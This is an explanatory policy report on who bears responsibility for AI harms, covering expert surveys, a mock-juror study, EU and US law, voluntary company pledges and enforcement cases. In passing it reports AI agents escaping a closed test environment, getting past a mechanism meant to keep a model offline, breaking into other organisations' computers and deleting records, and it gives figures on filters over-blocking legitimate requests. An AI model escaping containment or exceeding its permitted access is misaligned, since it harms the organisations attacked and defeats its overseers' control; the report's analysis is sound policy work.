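In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to rate how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) both had median ratings of 4 to 5 for most of the 24 risks. Members of the public affected by AI had medians of 2 to 3 for most risks. Users' medians were no higher than 3 in the main results, although the paper's discussion section describes their responsibility as moderate to high.

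The experts' ratings of vulnerability were almost the reverse. Users and the affected public had medians of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, developers typically had 3 to 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly had 2. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicines, where the public is most exposed and manufacturers and regulators are expected to protect it. Those industries have compulsory standards and established liability rules to make manufacturers act, but AI mostly lacks them.

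Saeri and colleagues also give a reason to start with developers. The same model can help with malware, disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard in the model may reduce several harms at once. They add that deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

However, the ratings don't identify the least-cost avoider. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected one rating for all three. An expert could give a developer 5 for creating a danger that someone else could prevent more cheaply. The researchers didn't ask what any precaution would cost or whether it would work.

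The list of actors also left out banks, platforms and phone networks. Finance appears in the study only as a sector highly vulnerable to fraud and scams. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Jurors also have to divide responsibility, and when an AI system is involved they can blame it as well. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American adults online, all with university degrees. Each participant read two of four invented cases in which a victim lost $100,000. They divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the person who had used the AI, the company behind it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other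 three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system at least once. This was more common when the company's product had contributed to the loss:

| Case | Answers that put some fault on the AI system |
|---|---|
| An AI system reveals an unpublished novel | 40% |
| An AI agent deletes a shop's records | 37% |
| A swindler uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping | 16% |
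| A man with kidney disease follows a friend's diet and fasting advice | 10% |

In the second round, the victim or the user took on some of the AI system's share of the blame in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73%). Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". One might instead expect the company to take over the whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee.

The 73% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because it counts an answer as leakage even when everyone's share rises in proportion. In the case of the novel, three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One then moved the whole 15% to the company. Another raised the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user, which counts as leakage. The third gave the victim 25%, the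 company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. If proportional increases don't count, blame leaked to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

This matters for prevention because a company that expects to pay less of the damages has less reason to buy a safeguard. But the study's sample was small, and real jurors discuss a case before deciding it.

The kidnapping case is the closest to ordinary voice-clone fraud. A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer pleading for rescue, one with the company's AI and the others with older software, and shares them on a forum. A stranger plays one of them to the influencer's husband, who wires $100,000 without calling her. The police can't tell which recording the stranger used. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to prove that the company had contributed, so the case can't show whether people would blame a company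 whose product clearly did. They also gave participants no way to blame the forum or the bank that sent the money.

The company in all four cases had both developed and deployed its system, so the experiment doesn't show how people would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. Nguyen and colleagues note that a law Colorado's legislature passed in May 2026 divides responsibility between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to how much each was at fault.

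### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain before any harm occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. A firm that modifies someone else's model may also count as a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for this at a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

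| Role | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, summarise the training data |
| Downstream modifier above the threshold | The same duties, but only for its own changes |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Assess and reduce risks, including foreseeable misuse, and design for human oversight |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, put a competent person in charge |

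Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that courts or schools use for certain decisions. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Providers of the most capable models have further duties.

Sometimes none of these roles includes a duty to prevent misuse. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, so a voice-cloning app meant for dubbing films or reading aloud would probably not count as high-risk. The app's maker would have to mark the recordings as artificial. The Act would not require the maker to check that the speaker had agreed, though data protection law might. The developer of the speech model would at most have to document it. A firm that fine-tunes the model would rarely do enough training to reach the threshold, even though much less training can remove a model's safeguards.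 Only criminal law is likely to apply to a person who uses the app for fraud.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act deals with the malicious use of AI agents. The code of practice for general-purpose models is much more demanding and includes extensive measures to prevent misuse, but it is voluntary, and those measures apply only to the most capable models.

The Act also relies on providers to pass information down the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough when many firms contribute to one outcome, and they expect AI agents to make it harder. Providers also can't disclose weaknesses they haven't found. Saeri and colleagues add that when many actors share a responsibility, each may leave it to the others. Naming a least-cost avoider reduces that risk, because one party then knows it is responsible.

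### Strengthening society's defences

If developers can't control every copy of a model, governments can better protect the targets of attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, define resilience as society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They would still try to make models behave well, as one defence among many.

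The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and the essay argues that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

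The same approach could work against biological weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures also help against an attacker who never used AI. They don't all fail at once if somebody finds a cheap way to train a powerful model, whereas restrictions on a few developers might.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change in computer security was painful, and that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies are still poorly protected. Resilience also requires many organisations to act, which is harder for a government to arrange than giving orders to a handful of AI companies. It takes public money and coordination that the US government has so far mostly failed to provide.

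They count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on those companies, but an economist could reply that this is its main defect. When banks delay payments in the worked example, they and their customers bear $5m and the victims still lose $8m. The developer pays none of this $13m, so it has no more reason than before to add the consent check, even where swindlers can't easily switch and the check would be cheaper. If its next model makes more convincing voices, the banks may have to spend more on defences, but that won't affect the developer's decision to release the model.

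Saeri and colleagues add that competition makes this worse, because a developer that slows down to make its model safer may fall behind its rivals. They suggest that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could move some of the cost back to developers.

One party can take a precaution while another helps pay for it. Banks could run the payment delay while voice-cloning companies contribute to its cost, which would keep the precaution that works and give developers a reason to reduce fraud. But a government could collect this charge only from companies it can identify and bill, not from an anonymous publisher of a free model abroad. If the charge depended on how much fraud each product had caused, someone would also have to trace each fake voice to the software that made it, which the police in the invented kidnapping case could not do.

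## What do AI companies do without being made to?

AI companies take some precautions that no law requires. They write rules for their customers, train models to refuse certain requests and sometimes withhold a model from release. Since 2023 they have also made public promises about safety, mostly at governments' request. How much regulators still need to do depends on whether these precautions work and whether companies keep them up when they become expensive.

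### How companies limit misuse

Most companies start with a usage policy, a list of things that customers may not do with the product. Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that 15 of 16 AI companies had published such limits by the end of 2024. A usage policy gives the company grounds to close a swindler's account, though it takes little effort to write and won't deter swindlers, who are already breaking the criminal law.

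Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The model usually has only the user's words to go on, and a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw. Many companies therefore add filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A company can update a filter without retraining the model, which helps when people find a new way around the refusals.

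Filters also block legitimate requests, and when misuse is rare, they can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 90 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Some of the customers it wrongly blocks will leave for a competitor with a looser filter.

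Companies also ban accounts, though a determined offender can open another one. Some publish reports on the misuse they have caught, from which other companies and the police can learn what to look for. These reports cover only what the company noticed and chose to disclose, so they are a poor measure of how much misuse there is.

None of this works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, because the company can't see the requests.

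### Releasing a model to a few users first

A developer can also limit who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model instead of releasing it to everyone. The model was very good at finding software flaws. The participants included companies that maintain widely used software, and the limited release gave them time to repair it.

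Guerreiro and colleagues see Glasswing as an example of beta testing, in which a developer tries a product on a limited group to learn about its risks. When they first presented their model of AI regulation, people often doubted that a company would hold back a product for this reason.

In their model, the chance that a test reveals anything useful is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of test users, κ is the number of users needed to make a useful result certain, and α is a number below 1 that describes how quickly information builds up. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has a 10% chance of revealing something useful, and a test on 250,000 has a 50% chance. Because the harm to others during the test grows in proportion to the number of users, the larger test does 25 times as much harm but is only five times as likely to reveal something useful.

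Even a successful test leaves some uncertainty, because long-term harm may differ from harm in the first few months. The choice of testers also matters, since Glasswing's participants could show Anthropic what the model could do but had little reason to behave like criminals. The head start for defenders lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model.

Guerreiro and colleagues expect companies to test less than society would want, because developers bear only part of the harm and may underestimate it. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2025 that the only way to deal with the risks was to "ship product and learn". Developers do learn from a full release, but bystanders bear much of the harm it causes.

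### How well companies kept their 2023 pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and use AI on problems such as climate change. The White House set no penalties for breaking these promises and did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept them.

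Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Some promises fared much better than others:

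| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It describes what its model can do | 16 |
| It describes inappropriate uses | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its tests cover every risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
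| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which they also do to sell the models. They scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run the model. Eleven companies scored zero on this, and none scored above two-thirds. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible with those scores.

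The study measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that it didn't discuss publicly would have scored zero for it. Other scores were too generous. Companies whose models produced no sound or pictures got full credit for the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, and without that commitment the overall average falls to just under half. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and require it to publish evidence that outsiders can check.

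### Promises to pause

After the pledges, the leading developers wrote safety frameworks, and some places now require parts of them. In a framework, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before going further. Developers jointly promised to do this at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what competitors did. It withdrew this commitment in February 2026.

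In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is weaker than the old one because it depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down, at some disadvantage to itself. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (getting it to behave as intended). It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely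 more than a few months apart.

The effect on the whole field is probably smaller, because the delay doesn't apply to Anthropic's rivals, who can use the six weeks to catch up or pull ahead.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a short safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

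| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff who run the company's controls | Monitor models during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and see that staff fix problems |

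The outside auditor improves on the 2023 pledges, which left companies to assess themselves. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, which answers to shareholders, who don't bear bystanders' losses. The dangers named in the first layer are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could therefore follow the Accord in full and still sell a service that clones voices without consent.

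The Accord has no deadlines, no penalties and no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

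The signatories of the White House's voluntary AI safety accord may not have to change much. They already followed several of its practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Controls can also fail. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a second voluntary government scheme, which lets developers submit their most capable models for official review before release. He had revoked President Biden's compulsory rules 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

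### Can companies regulate themselves?

Companies know their own models best and can act faster than regulators or legislatures. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

But a company can know about a danger and do nothing. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers.

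Reputation gives companies a reason to act on what they know. In the first section's voice-cloning example, the safeguard paid for itself once the company expected to bear more than a quarter of the fraud losses. Bad publicity could have the same effect as damages if enough customers left. Publicity works best when people can see the harm and know whose product caused it, as when Grok publicly posted images on X that showed people undressed. It works less well against phone fraud, because victims rarely find out which program made the voice.

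Amodei thinks good practices also spread through competition for staff, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that this pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

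Competition can also punish a careful company. Suppose two rivals each earn $100m a year, and a safeguard costs $10m. A company that adopts it alone also loses $20m of business to its rival, because the safeguard annoys customers. Each company that goes without it causes scandals that cost both companies $8m. One company's earnings are then:

| $m a year | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does not |
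|---|---|---|
| Company adopts the safeguard | 90 | 62 |
| Company does not | 112 | 84 |

Each company earns $22m more without the safeguard, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it and each earns $84m. Each would earn $90m if both adopted it, so they would welcome a law that forced both to do so.

This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, but only when the harm also hurts the industry. If each company's scandals cost the two companies $4m apiece instead of $8m, they would earn $92m each without the safeguard. They would then oppose the law, even if bystanders were losing hundreds of millions.

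A leading company may have another motive for supporting a rule that slows everyone, which is that the rule may help it keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Such a rule could still be good, but the leader's interest in it is a reason not to let the leader write it.

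### What companies ask governments to do

OpenAI has changed its position on state laws. In August 2024 it wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047 to oppose the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary federal arrangement that would spare companies from burdensome state AI laws. But according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach known as "reverse federalism".

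In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that the rules must be shared, because OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

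They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model has a lower score. But perplexity may be a poor measure of how well an agent can break into a computer system, so a limit based on it could miss some dangerous abilities. The proposal also has larger gaps. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

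Anthropic's proposals of the same day would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. They would also limit how fast AI could improve itself without human guidance and slow the development of the most capable models. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further "in most areas".

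Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress with some provisions that went in the opposite direction. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The bill would have preempted, or overridden, some state AI laws. It would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so fraud would not have counted, however large the losses.

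*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of Congress, and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few interested offices and left out some of what the company wanted, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company later said it would revise the bill.

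In his November essay, Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability law and doesn't want compliance with AI regulations to protect companies from lawsuits, which is more than a company's narrow interest would suggest. Leaving compliant companies open to lawsuits would address Sarel's worry that they will do only what the rules require. By contrast, OpenAI tried in its 2023 terms to pass the cost of other people's claims on to users.

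But Amodei would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. In the first section's example, a voice-cloning company that had installed the consent check could argue that it owed nothing for the remaining $10m of fraud. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

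## What can regulators do under laws they already have?

AI companies have to obey many laws that are older than their products, such as those against fraud, deceptive advertising and the misuse of personal data. Most of these laws apply whatever technology the offender uses. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that it was not yet time for new laws. Regulators have had some success with the old ones, though the offence they could prove was often not the harm people had complained about.

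### Consumer protection

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The unfairness test resembles an economist's cost-benefit comparison. In the first section's example, a voice-cloning company refused to spend $5m on a check that would have prevented $20m of fraud. The victims could hardly have avoided those losses, and the benefits of skipping the check were much smaller. The FTC would have a plausible case if it could show that the company's own product was causing the fraud.

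Deception is easier to prove, but deception cases usually protect a company's customers rather than bystanders. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 over claims it couldn't support. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total for false claims about an AI marketing service.

The FTC tried to go further with Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. One of its features wrote product reviews, and Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of unfair practices and of giving customers the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from offering any service for writing reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented.

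A year later the FTC, with Ferguson now in charge, cancelled the ban. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review old orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

- The supplier wrote the deceptive marketing material.
- The product is deceptive by its nature.
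- The supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law.

The FTC decided that Rytr fit none of them. Its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit, and the complaint didn't identify any published fake reviews.

That lack of evidence was a serious weakness. Ferguson's comparison of Rytr to makers of pencils and word processors is less convincing, because a pencil maker can't see that one customer has written a thousand reviews. The third situation could still cover a voice-cloning company that keeps serving a customer after victims report him.

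The FTC has been more aggressive about AI agents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Ferguson had rejected the idea that a company is excused because the agent it deployed acted independently. This is consistent with his position on Rytr, because in that case a customer would have done the deceiving, whereas the companies themselves were running the agents that broke into other people's computers. The FTC has not announced a result.

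Even when the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks an order, so cancelling Rytr's order also removed the threat of those fines.

The law is worded broadly enough that officials can use it for very different purposes. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" AI answers to comply with state laws, such as Colorado's, might be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the policy would make the government an arbiter of truth.

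### Data protection

European data protection law is better suited to externalities, because it protects anyone whose personal data a company uses, including people who were never its customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and must explain what it does with the data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to use these powers against ChatGPT. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, sets out most of the history:

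| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 20, 2023 | A data breach exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations |
| March 30, 2023 | The Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| April 11, 2023 | It suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes |
| January 26, 2024 | It opened proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| February 15, 2024 | Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base |
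| November 2, 2024 | The Garante fined OpenAI €15m and ordered a six-month publicity campaign |
| March 21, 2025 | The court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount |
| March 18, 2026 | The court annulled the whole decision |

The Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained its models without establishing a legal basis, failed to report the breach to it and had no system for checking users' ages. The court ruled that the Garante no longer had the authority to impose the fine, and did not decide whether any of these findings were correct.

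When a company has a base in an EU country, the GDPR puts that country's regulator in charge of cases that cross borders. The Garante argued that this rule didn't apply because OpenAI had committed the violations before it had a recognised base. The court held that the rule applies unless a regulator has already made its final decision when the base is recognised. The Garante hadn't, so it should have sent the case to Ireland, as other national authorities did with theirs.

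A company under investigation can therefore change its regulator by opening a subsidiary. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, calls the choice of country "a strategic lever for risk management". The rule's purpose is to prevent the separate and conflicting cases a company might otherwise face across Europe. Ireland's regulator can still take up the accusations.

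The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes similar results in Ireland. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta added safeguards before it went ahead almost a year later. That August the regulator went to court to stop X from training Grok on such posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

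These interventions worked because the companies wanted to keep operating in Europe and each week of delay hurt them. After the Rome ruling, national regulators still have the power to take urgent temporary measures. But a negotiated change binds only the company that agreed to it. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, so other developers still had no ruling on whether that kind of training was legal.

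### Online safety

Online safety laws require internet services to reduce certain dangers to their users and the public. Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As Parliament passed it, the Act covered search engines, pornography sites and services where users see one another's content. A chatbot that talks to only one person at a time could fall outside all three categories.

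In May 2025 Ofcom began investigating Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site called Undress.cc. That November it fined the company £50,000 for having no effective age checks and another £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Itai Tech had by then blocked visitors from Britain. The block probably helped some potential victims, but the main violation was that children could have seen pornography on the site. A site with effective age checks could have complied with that rule and still let adults make fake nudes of their colleagues. Ofcom is using other duties in the Online Safety Act in its investigation of X over Grok's images.

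The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks they create for society, reduce them and pay for an independent audit each year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties now apply to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Companies have four months to comply after the Commission designates a service, so it is too early to know what difference the duties make.

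### Phone calls and payments

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid $150 for the recording. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, confirmed that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent to use such a voice.

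That ruling came too late to cover Kramer's calls. The FCC instead fined him $6m for faking the number they appeared to come from, which would have been just as illegal with a human voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had vouched for the caller's right to use the number without verifying it. Lingo paid $1m and agreed to check its customers more carefully, while the company whose software cloned the voice paid nothing.

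Fining Lingo makes sense if the phone company can prevent the harm at a lower cost than anyone else. Checking who is entitled to use a phone number also works against frauds that don't involve AI.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party had not approved the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025.

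Financial regulators can use existing rules to make banks look for impersonation. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency told banks about the warning signs of deepfake fraud and asked them to mention deepfakes when they report suspicious transactions. The FTC has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, under which it can seek fines for a first violation. The rule doesn't cover a scammer who pretends to be somebody's grandchild, though that is still fraud under criminal law.

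### Criminal law and the Justice Department's guidance

Criminal law works best against a person who meant to do harm and whom the police can identify. In October 2024 a British court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included making and selling child abuse images. He had used AI software to make some of the images from photographs of real children. Prosecutors didn't need a new AI law, because British law had covered realistic fake images of this kind since the 1990s.

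Existing law works much less well when an AI agent does something nobody intended. The main American law against hacking applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason. In the Hugging Face break-in, prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary intent, not just that the company set up its test badly.

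On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued nine pages of guidance on how federal prosecutors should judge companies that develop or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) promised to keep prosecuting misconduct that involves AI. But Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance creates no new legal duties.

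The guidance matters because prosecutors consider a company's internal controls when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms to settle. They will ask whether the controls are well designed, have enough resources and work in practice. They will also ask what the company allowed its AI to do and who was responsible for overseeing it. Telling an AI agent to "follow the law" is not enough. A company can still get credit for sensible controls that fail, especially if it finds the problem early and reports it.

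Using AI doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not a crime in itself. Handing a task to an AI agent doesn't protect employees who knowingly took part in a crime or, for some offences, deliberately avoided learning about it. Weak controls don't usually prove criminal intent, though there are exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to have controls against money laundering.

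The most specific part of the DOJ's instructions to prosecutors is about records. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that prosecutors will examine whether a company can give a reliable account of what people told a system to do and what it then did. Some businesses arrange for the AI provider not to store their questions and the model's answers. Prosecutors will ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks. It is not yet clear how they will treat a company that made the choice to protect people's privacy.

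Better records could help investigators trace harm to its source, which they could not do in many of the fraud examples. But the guidance gives a voice-cloning company little new reason to install a consent check. If its customers commit fraud and its staff neither take part nor deliberately ignore it, the company is unlikely to have committed a crime.

In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force can revise guidance as the technology changes.

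### Staff, money and companies abroad

Regulators need investigators to enforce these laws. For 2026, the FTC asked Congress for about $384m, $42m less than the year before, to fund 1,100 full-time staff. They review mergers and police deceptive practices across most of the American economy, so only a fraction of them can work on AI. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, only two of its five commissioner seats were filled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

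Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads European supervision of companies including Google, Meta, X and OpenAI. It had about 250 staff at the end of 2024. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported a significant increase in its AI work between 2021 and 2025. In December 2026 it was also questioning several global technology companies about AI agents, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026).

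Investigations of large companies can take years even when the technology is familiar. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) describes a penalty that followed complaints dating back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. An AI product may no longer be in use by the time a regulator finishes an eight-year investigation.

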